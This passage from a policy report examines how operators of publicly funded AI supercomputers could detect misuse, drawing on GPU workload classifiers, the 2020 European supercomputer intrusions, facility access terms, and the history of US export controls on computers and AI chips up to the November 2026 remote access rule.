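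Rahman and Tajdari come closest to a regulator's needs because they asked whether a GPU is training an AI model or doing something else. They ran 162 different workloads on nine models of Nvidia GPU, including training, inference, scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and mislabeled 3.06% of the other work as training. They put all the readings from each run in either the classifier's training data or its test data, never both, so this is a stricter test than MIT's. Accuracy fell when they deliberately disguised the training, sometimes by a lot.

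The experiments used about 117 GPU-hours in total and at most eight GPUs at a time. A national machine may run jobs on hundreds of GPUs, although training on several GPUs was easier to recognize in the experiments than training on one.

Even a perfect version would have limited use in a national AI program, where most users have permission to train models. It could show that a project approved for climate simulation was training a language model, or that a startup had stopped training and begun serving customers, but it couldn't separate legitimate training from misuse. U-Net, one of the most common models in MIT's data, learns to outline objects in images, and the readings would probably look much the same whether those objects were tumors or military vehicles.

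### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a center runs 100,000 jobs a year and one of them is harmful. A detector that caught that job and raised a false alarm on only 1% of the others would produce one true alert and about 1,000 false ones. That would be better performance than Rahman and Tajdari achieved on their easier question.

The general formula for the share of alerts that are true is:

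(p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

If 1 in 100,000 jobs is harmful, and a detector catches every harmful job but also flags 1% of harmless ones, about 0.1% of its alerts would be true. If each alert takes half an hour to check, staff would spend about 500 hours, or three months of one person's time, to find one harmful job. At a false alarm rate of 3.06%, there would be about 3,060 false alerts for each harmful job found. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before half the alerts were true.

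Heim and colleagues think a 5% error rate may be far too high for reports to regulators. A wrong report could put an innocent research group under government investigation.

An operator can reduce false alerts by checking fewer jobs. If it checks only its 200 largest projects and one of them is harmful, a 1% false alarm rate gives about two false alerts and one true one. This is why monitoring is more practical for large training runs than for small ones. An operator could also require two warning signs. If the second sign had the same 1% false alarm rate and was independent of the first, the 1,000 false alerts would fall to about ten. Real signs are rarely independent, because an unusual but honest project tends to look unusual in several ways.

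### How real cases came to light

In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how one center discovered the break-in. Davenport, a mathematician at the University of Bath, led the response for Balena, a university machine with about 400 users.

The intruders moved between centers through researchers' accounts. Many scientists use several supercomputers and log in with digital keys instead of typing a password each time. An intruder who steals a key can use it wherever that researcher has an account, and files in the researcher's folder may show where those accounts are.

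Bath learned of the attack from an outside warning. Late on 11 May the manager of Balena, who was on paternity leave, forwarded a warning about ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The subject line was vague, and staff did not start working on it together until the following afternoon. The German research center at Jülich had warned ARCHER through Cray, the computer manufacturer. On 13 May Bath's administrator concluded that the intruders had compromised Balena, and the team took it offline until 22 May.

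According to Davenport, the attack on Balena began around 3 May, more than a week before the warning. On other British machines, the intruders had gained full administrator control and left what was probably a tool for altering logs. Isambard's later design sends logs from all its systems to an off-site security center, where an intruder on the machine can't easily edit them.

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) did better at detecting the problem itself. SecurityWeek reported that the centre had detected malicious activity and cut off outside access while it investigated.

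Investigators disagreed about the motive. According to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), the security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centers, said a group was targeting academic sites to mine cryptocurrency. The University of Edinburgh denied that the ARCHER incident involved mining. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported nearly a dozen affected sites in *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020) and presented mining as the purpose. EGI's own statement of 20 May (2020) was more careful, mentioning mining software only "in some instances". Davenport suspects that the mining may have been camouflage, and wrote in 2026 that the academic centers still didn't know how the intruders had gained full control.

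Another case had a clearer financial motive. CERN's *Computer Security* describes how attackers took over dozens of servers at a site in the worldwide grid that processes data from CERN's particle collider, and mined cryptocurrency on them for months. The site's routine monitoring evidently failed to catch the mining quickly, even though it was unrelated to the site's physics work.

Approved users have mined cryptocurrency too. Copos and Peisert mention researchers caught mining on an NSF-owned supercomputer in 2014, but they don't describe how anyone noticed. Identity checks would not have helped, because these researchers had real accounts. Operators can still look for mining, because the program isn't on the project's list of programs and is unrelated to its subject.

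### When harmful work looks like research

Cryptocurrency mining is fairly easy to define as misuse because no approved project needs to do it. An operator who recognizes a mining program has found a breach.

Harmful AI development may use the same software, chips and number of GPU-hours as a legitimate project on the same machine. Two biology groups could each fine-tune the same protein model for a week on eight GPUs, one to design a vaccine and the other to make a toxin more potent. Their power draw, memory use and network traffic could be almost identical. The difference would be in the data, and a computing specialist might not recognize it even after opening the files.

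Some legitimate work also looks dangerous by design. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, which sets out the funding terms for Isambard-AI, lists AI safety research among the machine's main purposes. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people, or remove its safeguards, to learn how to prevent such behavior. An operator who hadn't read the proposal could easily mistake that work for an attack.

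The mining cases are still relevant to AI because a thief with a stolen key gets a project's trusted status as well as its GPU-hours, so someone on a restricted list could use the machine without being screened. Login records are the best defense against this. If all of a project's members work in Leeds and its account suddenly becomes active from another continent at three in the morning, staff have a good reason to call the project leader.

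Centers also need to warn each other about misuse. Davenport criticizes British centers for keeping information within small groups, which left universities outside those groups worse off than Bath. The same practice could make it harder to catch a developer who moved a suspicious project from one public machine to another.

### What the terms allow

Operators need a legal right to monitor use and act on misuse, and public programs can write one into their terms. The University of Bristol, for example, has broad powers over Isambard. Users may run only the project they described, and if the university asks, they must provide information about their files so that it can check that they are following the terms.

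The university can halt any program, or slow or stop a data transfer, when necessary to protect its legitimate interests, the system or other users. It can suspend access if a user seems to be breaking the terms, and will discuss the matter with the project's leader. If it reasonably concludes there has been a serious breach, or that the user poses a security risk, it can close the accounts.

Bristol can also pass details of a project, or of the user's files, to UKRI or to any government or judicial authority that requires them. Users must cooperate when the university has to supply information about how they used the system. A regulator with the authority to demand it could therefore get a lot of information from Isambard without a new law.

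Under *Schedule 1*, UKRI can inspect records connected with its grant and ask for progress reports. But the grant paid for buying and running the machine, and its terms expressly exclude users' individual research projects. To look into a particular job, UKRI would have to rely on Bristol's access terms or on its own agreements with users.

CINECA, the Italian center that hosts one of EuroHPC's largest machines, has similar rules. Users may work only for the purpose of their account, and the center forbids any use that the EU AI Act doesn't allow. It can withdraw access for a serious violation. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, for example, but CINECA couldn't identify a social scoring model from its power draw. The AI Act clause mostly gives the center grounds to act once it learns of a violation another way.

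IndiaAI lists four safeguards on its portal: multi-factor logins, role-based access, restrictions on internet addresses, and regular audits. The address restriction lets users connect only from approved addresses, which would have blocked many of the stolen keys in 2020, but it doesn't show what approved users do once connected. The audits could be more useful, but the portal doesn't explain who does them, how often, or whether they cover the work itself or only accounts and bills. Since private companies run the machines, IndiaAI would need audit rights in its contracts with them to check directly how the machines are used.

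### Confidentiality, academic freedom and small teams

Many users have good reasons to keep their work private. The hospital-notes company handles patient records, and other users may have unpublished results or trade secrets. If they feared that staff would read their files, some would move to a commercial cloud and others would stop applying. CINECA promises to protect confidentiality and to use stored information only for administrative, operational, monitoring and security purposes. But "monitoring" is a broad word, and a list of what the center collects, who can see it and when it deletes the records would serve users better.

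Monitoring also raises concerns about academic freedom. Researchers who study extremist propaganda or cyberattacks need to know that they won't lose their accounts because their subject is unusual. Operators can reduce this risk by checking whether a job matches the approved project and leaving judgments of the project's worth to the scientists who reviewed it. In the rare cases where a job's content matters, an independent expert should review it, since systems administrators have no special knowledge of toxins or propaganda.

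The staff is also small. During the 2020 attack, Bath's team consisted mainly of Davenport, one system administrator, one research software engineer and an IT security manager. The university had no specific plan for a security incident on its supercomputer, and the email system was filing the team's messages as spam. A national center has more people, but most of them keep the machine running and help users with their code. A program would have to pay someone to review alerts every day.

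Automatic collection takes little effort by comparison. A sensible approach would be to log the outer layers for every job, run simple checks on all of them and have a person investigate only a few. Opening a user's files should require a written reason and a second person's approval, because it intrudes far more on privacy than a power reading does.

### Checking the job against the proposal

A national program can compare what users said they would do with what they are doing. Ordinary cloud companies usually can't, because most customers never tell them what a machine is for and are free to change how they use it. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies collect statements of intended use from their largest customers. National programs already have these statements, often with comments from expert reviewers, and a user who departs from the approved purpose may be breaking the terms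 even if the new work is harmless.

For the hospital-notes company, the proposal describes fine-tuning one open language model on eight GPUs for three weeks. The operator would expect a few long training jobs, a large download at the start and little outside traffic afterwards. Several things would look out of place:

- Hundreds of short inference jobs, with outside requests arriving all day, would suggest that the company was already serving customers. That would break Isambard's ban on commercial use.
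- Large transfers to a country that the company never mentioned might mean that a partner was using its allocation.
- A simulation or mining program would have no obvious connection with hospital notes.
- Weeks of idle GPUs would probably mean that the project was in trouble, and the operator could offer help or give the time to someone else.

Most mismatches have innocent causes. Experiments fail, students graduate, and better models come out halfway through a project. Suppose a program has 500 projects, one of which is a real problem, and 5% of the honest ones drift far enough from their descriptions to trigger a query. Staff would send about 26 emails to find the one bad project. That would be too many false alarms for reports to a regulator, but it's manageable for polite questions to project leaders, who can update their descriptions in a few minutes.

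The application form should ask for facts that an operator can check, such as the largest number of GPUs a job will use, whether it will train or run a model, the base model, the countries the data will come from, and whether outsiders will be able to query the result. Free text about a project's benefits to society is useful to reviewers but hard to compare with a log.

Another organization usually holds the proposal, so the operator also needs access to it, or at least to these fields. Isambard's project record includes a description, which partly meets this need.

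The check is weakest against a user who does the kind of computing they proposed but on different data. Someone with permission to fine-tune a protein model could train it on a different set of proteins, and every measurement taken from outside the job would still match the proposal. Many programs have another chance to catch this when the project ends, because they require a final report. Isambard's terms also require users to share useful results with the public. A group that used its whole allocation but can't produce a model, a paper or even notes on a failed experiment should expect further questions.

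## What export control enforcement has shown

American officials compared computer logs with declared purposes decades before anyone proposed doing so for AI. They did this under export controls, which require a license to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. Since the 1980s they have set performance thresholds for computers, checked who was buying them and inspected machines after delivery. Most of those machines were in foreign countries and belonged to the buyer, so only some of the results apply to a shared national facility.

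### Limits on computer speed

Until 2006 the US rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, an estimate of the most arithmetic a machine could do if every processor stayed busy. In the early 1990s US rules treated any machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer. A reform announced in 1995 replaced that single threshold with separate limits for four groups of countries. Close allies could buy almost anything, and embargoed states almost nothing. Most of the argument was over the third group, about 50 countries including China, India, Pakistan and Russia.

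| Announced | License limit for civilian buyers in the third group (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years. Chips that doubled in speed every 18 to 24 months would have become only about 9 to 18 times as fast in that time. Manufacturers were also putting more processors into each server, and they complained that the rules covered ordinary business machines. In 1999 the rating of Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, brought it under the export rules for the third group. Apple exaggerated this in its advertisements, boasting that the government had classified the G4 as a weapon.

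The Clinton administration relied heavily on a study by Stanford University researchers when it planned the 1995 reform. The researchers argued that a limit works only if dangerous uses need much more computing power than people can buy freely. If ordinary machines become fast enough for those uses, no threshold can separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones.

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeatedly criticized the increases. In 1998 it found that officials had not analyzed what countries of concern could do with machines between the old and new limits. In 2000 it called the system ineffective because a country could link many computers below the limit to get the power of one above it. It also considered MTOPS outdated and wanted a panel of experts to look for alternatives. In 2002 it found that the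 administration had not properly justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure based on high-precision arithmetic. Counting only that arithmetic, a single H100 is more than a hundred times as fast as the 2002 limit allowed.

The linking problem mostly disappears inside one national facility, because the scheduler's log records how many GPUs each job uses together, but it returns when a team splits its work across machines.

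GAO's other complaint applies directly to subsidized programs. Officials in India and the EU have set ceilings for quick approval without a public account of what a harmful project could do beneath them. American presidents at least had to announce each new MTOPS limit and send Congress a justification, which auditors could examine. Faster chips increase the computation that a ceiling set in GPU-hours allows, but nobody has to announce the change.

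### The Cray in Delhi

American officials attached conditions to the most powerful computers they allowed to be exported. The buyer had to agree to a safeguard plan with rules for running the computer. A license could require physical guards, passwords, limits on remote terminals and unannounced inspections. It could also require that usage logs be read every day and kept for at least a year, and it could bar users of particular nationalities.

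In the late 1980s, India accepted American conditions on the use of an imported supercomputer. Its weather service wanted a two-processor Cray X-MP to forecast the monsoon, but some American officials feared that Indian scientists would use it for nuclear weapons research or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. In 1987 the US approved a slower, single-processor version. India had to use the machine only for weather and related research, keep out unapproved users, including people from the Soviet bloc, and accept American oversight of how it ran.

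The Indian government also decided to build its own supercomputer. In 1988 it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), with roughly 300 million rupees and three years to produce one. C-DAC finished the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its designers linked many small processors from Inmos, a British company, instead of buying one very fast machine. GAO described the same way around the limits nine years later.

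The controls backfired only in part. The refusal gave C-DAC a mission and political support, and C-DAC still builds many of India's public supercomputers. But India also wanted a computer industry for its own reasons, and its weather forecasters kept buying foreign machines, including new Crays in 2018.

A shared national facility can adopt most of a safeguard plan without diplomacy, because a British official inspecting a computer in Bristol doesn't infringe on another country's sovereignty. The operator already keeps logs and sets terms of access. A center that runs 100,000 jobs a year averages about 274 a day, so one person spending a minute on each job's log could review them all in under five hours.

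That person would learn less than the inspectors in Delhi could. An unapproved program would stand out among the handful that a weather center runs, but less so among the constantly changing code at an AI facility. The limit on remote terminals also can't carry over, since nearly everybody who uses a modern supercomputer does so remotely.

Today, a startup that found a public center's rules too strict could open an account with a commercial cloud instead of spending three years building a computer. The cloud provider would probably ask the startup fewer questions about its plans.

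### Russian laboratories with civilian projects

Under the 1995 reform, an exporter could sell a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in the third group of countries without a license, but not to a military one. The government left the exporter to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. Two American companies soon showed the weakness of that arrangement.

In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories. The company said it had thought they were for environmental work. Around the same time, an IBM subsidiary supplied 17 computers to the other laboratory, Arzamas-16. The sales became a scandal in early 1997, after Russia's atomic energy minister spoke publicly about the laboratories' new American computers.

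The IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.5 million, the maximum criminal fine of $500,000 for each computer, on sales of about $1.5 million. Silicon Graphics settled in 2003, more than six years after its sales, with a criminal fine of $1 million and a civil penalty of $182,000.

The government tightened the rules much sooner. In 1997 the Commerce Department put both laboratories on its new Entity List. Congress then required exporters to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group of countries, and required officials to visit each machine after delivery.

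Both laboratories were known institutions, not front companies, so anyone who recognized the name should have asked more questions. These cases support running a list check on every applicant, however small the request. They also show that a plausible civilian purpose is weak evidence of how a computer will be used, because a weapons laboratory can have a real environmental program and use the same computer for weapons work.

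A national program is better placed than a computer company to notice this kind of deception. The seller saw its customer mainly at the time of the sale, while the operator of a shared machine sees users log in every day and can block them as soon as it has doubts. But program staff under pressure to sign up users can have the same motives as a salesman, so someone with no sign-up target should do the list check.

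### When the whole center is on the list

In February 2015 the Commerce Department added four Chinese institutions to the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The department said that NUDT had used American parts to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which it believed were being used in "nuclear explosive activities". Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, was then the fastest computer in the world and used Intel processors.

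Within 16 months China had a new record holder, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, which used Chinese-designed processors and ran about three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test. NUDT later upgraded Tianhe-2 with accelerator chips it had designed itself, replacing the Intel chips it could no longer buy. Chinese engineers had been working on these processors for years, so the listing can't have caused all of this, but it made clear that China would need them.

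In 2019 the Commerce Department added several aliases to the university's entry and also listed the supercomputer maker Sugon and some of its affiliates. In April 2021 it listed seven more organizations, including the supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou and the chip designer Phytium.

This round probably hurt more, because Chinese designers still depended on foreign factories. TSMC, which had made Phytium's chips, reportedly stopped taking new orders from the company. China also became more secretive, so American officials had less information about the supercomputers it built. By late 2021 researchers were reporting that it had two capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, but its centers had not submitted either to the public ranking of the fastest machines.

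These cases are unusual because the targets were shared national facilities. The Guangzhou center served universities and companies as well as any military users, and the listing cut off American parts for the whole center. A public center elsewhere faces a milder version of this risk. If it lets a restricted organization do weapons work, supplier governments may penalize the whole center, which would harm every legitimate project on the machine.

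The Entity List is less useful for screening than it looks. Until recently, a listing mostly affected what an organization could receive and didn't by itself stop its researchers from running jobs on a computer abroad. In the ACCESS case, NSF used its funding terms to exclude people affiliated with listed institutions.

### Smuggled chips and scarce inspectors

Since October 2022 the US has required licenses to send its most advanced AI chips to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes largely from resellers' advertisements, news reports and court cases.

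American prosecutors have brought a series of criminal cases. The table's details of the California, Florida and New York cases are allegations prosecutors made when they announced the cases.

| Where and when announced | Goods | Route |
|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | H100s and other Nvidia chips, in more than 20 shipments | Through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s delivered; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Through Malaysia and Thailand |
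| Texas, December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | From US warehouses, with false paperwork |
| New York, March 2026 | Servers worth about $2.5 billion, of which at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks | Through a company in Southeast Asia |

In the Texas case, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said others in the network used stand-in buyers and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. In the Florida case, the defendants allegedly used a company that had "Realtor" in its name but had never sold a house.

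The New York case is the largest and the most relevant to inspections. Prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. The prosecutors say the Southeast Asian buyer's warehouse held thousands of dummy servers that stood in for the real ones when auditors came to count them.

Officials call such a visit an end-use check. An inspector confirms that a controlled item is where the buyer said it would be and that the buyer is using it as declared. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out well over a thousand of these checks a year worldwide, but had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad as of 2025. One of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and the smuggling routes in three of these four cases ran through that region. An officer who visited two sites a week would see about 100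 a year.

GAO found in the 1990s that an inspection could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner was using it. Inspectors in China also needed the Chinese government's cooperation to visit at all.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, shows how long enforcement can take. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents visited the company with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

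Diplomacy slowed enforcement further. The Treasury secretary said Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

A single public computing center can count its chips without an officer flying in, because its own software contacts every GPU throughout the day and a missing one would show up as a failed machine. Dummy servers couldn't run jobs, so users would complain within the hour. If the center broke its terms, the government could change its management or its grant without asking a foreign court for help.

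Programs that rely on private clouds are more exposed. IndiaAI's 38,000 GPUs belong to many companies, and officials who see only bills can't be sure that each chip is where the provider says it is. Asking providers for regular automatic readings from each GPU, tied to its serial number, would remove most of the doubt at little cost. Canada would find this harder because its fund has no contract with the cloud companies.

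### Renting what they could not buy

Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. If a data center obtained its chips lawfully, these rentals were generally legal for most of the period. Export law covers the movement of goods, software and technical information, and a chip in Malaysia doesn't move when a customer in Shanghai uses it over the internet.

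The Commerce Department had held for years that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the export rules. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this view to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS treated hosted software similarly, as long as the foreign user couldn't download the code or receive controlled technology.

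This position made sense when officials worried mainly about companies copying American hardware. It fits AI badly because a developer who rents 4,000 GPUs for three months can train the same model as one who buys them.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance that narrowed the gap without changing the rules. It warned that a supplier could need a license if it knew that a cloud company would use its chips to train a model for a customer headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary commercial model didn't meet that test, and a supplier that didn't know the customer's purpose had probably broken no rule. The guidance also listed warning signs for suppliers to check for in data center customers.

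The department went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that the supplier knows will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries. The same applies to compute for companies whose ultimate parent is there, wherever they are registered. Exporters and data centers have to check who owns their customers. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

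Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work as one system count together. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving Chinese companies on this scale after its chips arrive.

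The limit is high. A company that ran 760 H100s at 40% of their peak for a year would do about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It could probably also rent 700 from each of three unconnected operators, and each rental would be within the limit. Splitting compute between suppliers would then get around this limit, just as linking machines got around the MTOPS limits.

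Data centers that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. The department calls the control a logical extension of its existing ones. Morrison Foerster considers some of the department's statements about the legality of earlier remote access contestable. John Moolenaar, who had written to NSF about ACCESS and chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

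The rule covers subsidized programs outside the US if they use American chips, but few are likely to reach the threshold. A full Fast Lane award from EuroHPC JU is enough to run 64 GPUs for a month. A Gigafactory, with capacity for large commercial customers, could reach the threshold with about 1% of its planned chips. Its consortium would have to check more than where a customer is registered, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin could meet EuroHPC JU's location requirement and still count toward the American limit.

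The rule requires licenses for exporting chips or transferring them abroad, so it does not seem to cover a foreign researcher who logs in to a public machine inside the US. The controls on American programs therefore still come mainly from their funders.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access as it does exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location that the commerce secretary determines could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition has no minimum amount of compute and isn't limited to machines abroad. It also covers access that results from negligence, so a public supercomputing center that carelessly let in the wrong user might be liable.

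The House passed the remote access bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate has not passed it. On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip bills to the year-end defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The remote access bill may not be among them, since the measures lawmakers proposed for the defense bill in July appear to have been the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, based on Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

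Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, have proposed a lighter measure. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). If the bill covered public supercomputing centers, they might find it useful to have a recognized place to report suspicions they couldn't prove.

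The November rule is stronger than the broader bill for now because it is in force, but it could lose some of its importance if Congress passes the bill. An agency can also rewrite a rule more quickly than Congress can change a law. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold, among other points.

### A machine that stays put

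Much of the work of export enforcement is locating chips. Agents trace servers through freight companies and warehouses because chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. Regulators do not have this problem with a GPU in a national facility, because the public owns the GPU or controls the building, and users have no hardware to ship when their projects end.

Users can still pass their GPU time to others. A project leader could lend an account to a colleague at a restricted institution, or run jobs for a company in return for a side payment. This is harder to hide than a resold server because the borrower has to keep logging in, and each login records the account and location. Diverted GPU-hours are also worth less than diverted chips, which keep working for years, because the hours end with the allocation.

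Approved users can also misuse their own allocations. The computers at the Russian laboratories and the Guangzhou center were where everyone thought they were, and the dispute was about how people used them. Moving the machine to a public building in a friendly country helps with this kind of misuse only by giving the operator better logs and a quicker way to close the account.

A trained model can also be copied and taken out of a data center, and an inspector checking the GPUs afterward would find none missing. A model the size of Sarvam 105B, with 106 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, takes up about 212 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The US included a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 but never enforced that rule. The Commerce Department deleted the category for model weights in the same November 2026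 rule that restricted remote access.

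## Conditions that come with imported chips

Most national GPU programs run on American-designed chips, and American law still applies to those chips after delivery. The US can therefore impose conditions on another country's program, as it did with India's Cray supercomputer in the 1980s. Today the conditions are mainly meant to keep compute away from China, and how directly they affect a program's users depends on who imported the machines.

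### From license to cutoff

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The US controls them there through its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods that depend on American technology or are made in factories that depend on it. The November 2026 rule on remote access kept the worldwide version of this control for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. If a European company designed a fast enough AI chip and had TSMC make it, American law would probably apply to that chip too.

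When a chip export requires a license, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can approve the sale on conditions. BIS may set physical and network security standards, bar certain people from using the machines, and require regular reports. It can then check the records or send an inspector, though it has few inspectors.

If the buyer breaks the conditions, BIS can revoke the license, impose fines or add the buyer to the Entity List. Installed chips would keep running, but the operator would struggle to get replacements, newer chips and perhaps technical support, so the center would decline over several years.

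A buyer can also lose its privileges without breaking any rule. In August 2025 BIS withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their chip factories in China. It didn't accuse them of a breach, and it later gave them annual approvals instead. A government that plans to run a supercomputer for five years can't assume that American terms will stay the same.

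### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners | UK, Canada, Germany, France, Japan | No national cap, but buyers had to certify that they would follow the rules |
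| Most other countries | India, Poland, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, UAE | A cap of about 50,000 H100 equivalents per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Licenses almost always refused |

A middle-tier government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the US. Companies could also import chips outside the cap if BIS approved them as trusted operators. An American cloud company with this status could build in many countries, as long as it kept most of its compute in the US and allied countries. A local company approved in one country could import up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents there by the end of 2027.

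The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) exempted small orders from licensing, up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per buyer per year. That is about 1,700 H100s, enough for most university clusters but not for Sarvam's 4,096. An Indian cloud company importing all of Sarvam's chips this way would have had to spread the order over three calendar years.

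The rule also divided the EU, placing only ten of the 27 member states in the top tier. Luxembourg, where EuroHPC JU has its headquarters, was in the middle tier, as were Poland, Portugal and Greece. A fully built Gigafactory in Poland, with 75,000 H100 equivalents, would have exceeded the national cap unless BIS had approved its owner.

Buyers in allied countries had to promise not to rent out the chips for certain large training runs without American permission. The promise applied to customers with headquarters or a parent company outside the allied group, and to models with private weights trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Isambard-AI is too small to train such a model in a reasonable time, so the promise would hardly have affected it. A fully built Gigafactory in Germany could train one within weeks, but would have needed American permission to do so for a Polish company. The operator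 would have had to know the size of the run and who owned the customer, which threshold reporting and customer screening also depend on.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) objected that the rule covered a wide range of ordinary products, regardless of their use or how small the cluster was. The association represents American chip companies, which stood to lose sales, but foreign governments also complained. Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

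### What governs exports now

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which confused exporters because parts of it repeated older requirements that still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed licenses for any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it was located.

The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, and there are no longer national caps. Exporters again need licenses for a list of countries that includes China, Russia and much of the Middle East. The Bureau of Industry and Security added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list because buyers there might divert chips.

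| Country | Under the Diffusion Rule | License needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Germany, Canada | No cap | No |
| India, Poland | Capped | No |
| UAE | Capped | No, for the government and approved companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Capped | Yes |
| Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore | Capped | Yes, except for American-owned companies |
| China | Effectively banned | Yes; case-by-case review for some chips |

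The entry for China reflects the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved chips roughly in the H200's class to case-by-case review in January. Some restrictions still apply where the entry is "no". A British or Indian data center, for example, can't supply a weapons program, and it may need a license to rent the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s to Chinese-owned companies.

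The exception for American-owned companies could change how governments build their programs. A public laboratory in Brazil now needs an American license for its own GPU cluster, while an American cloud company in São Paulo doesn't, provided the exporter files certain reports. A government in a hurry might therefore rent from the American company, which would hold the usage records.

The November rule also gives governments a reason to police their private data centers. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department will consider import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status for the whole country. A careless cloud company in India could therefore make it harder for Indian universities to get chips.

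### Approved data centers

Licensing each chip shipment separately is slow, so in 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended Validated End-User (VEU) status, an older scheme for trusted foreign buyers, to data centers. Once approved, a center can receive controlled chips under a general authorization.

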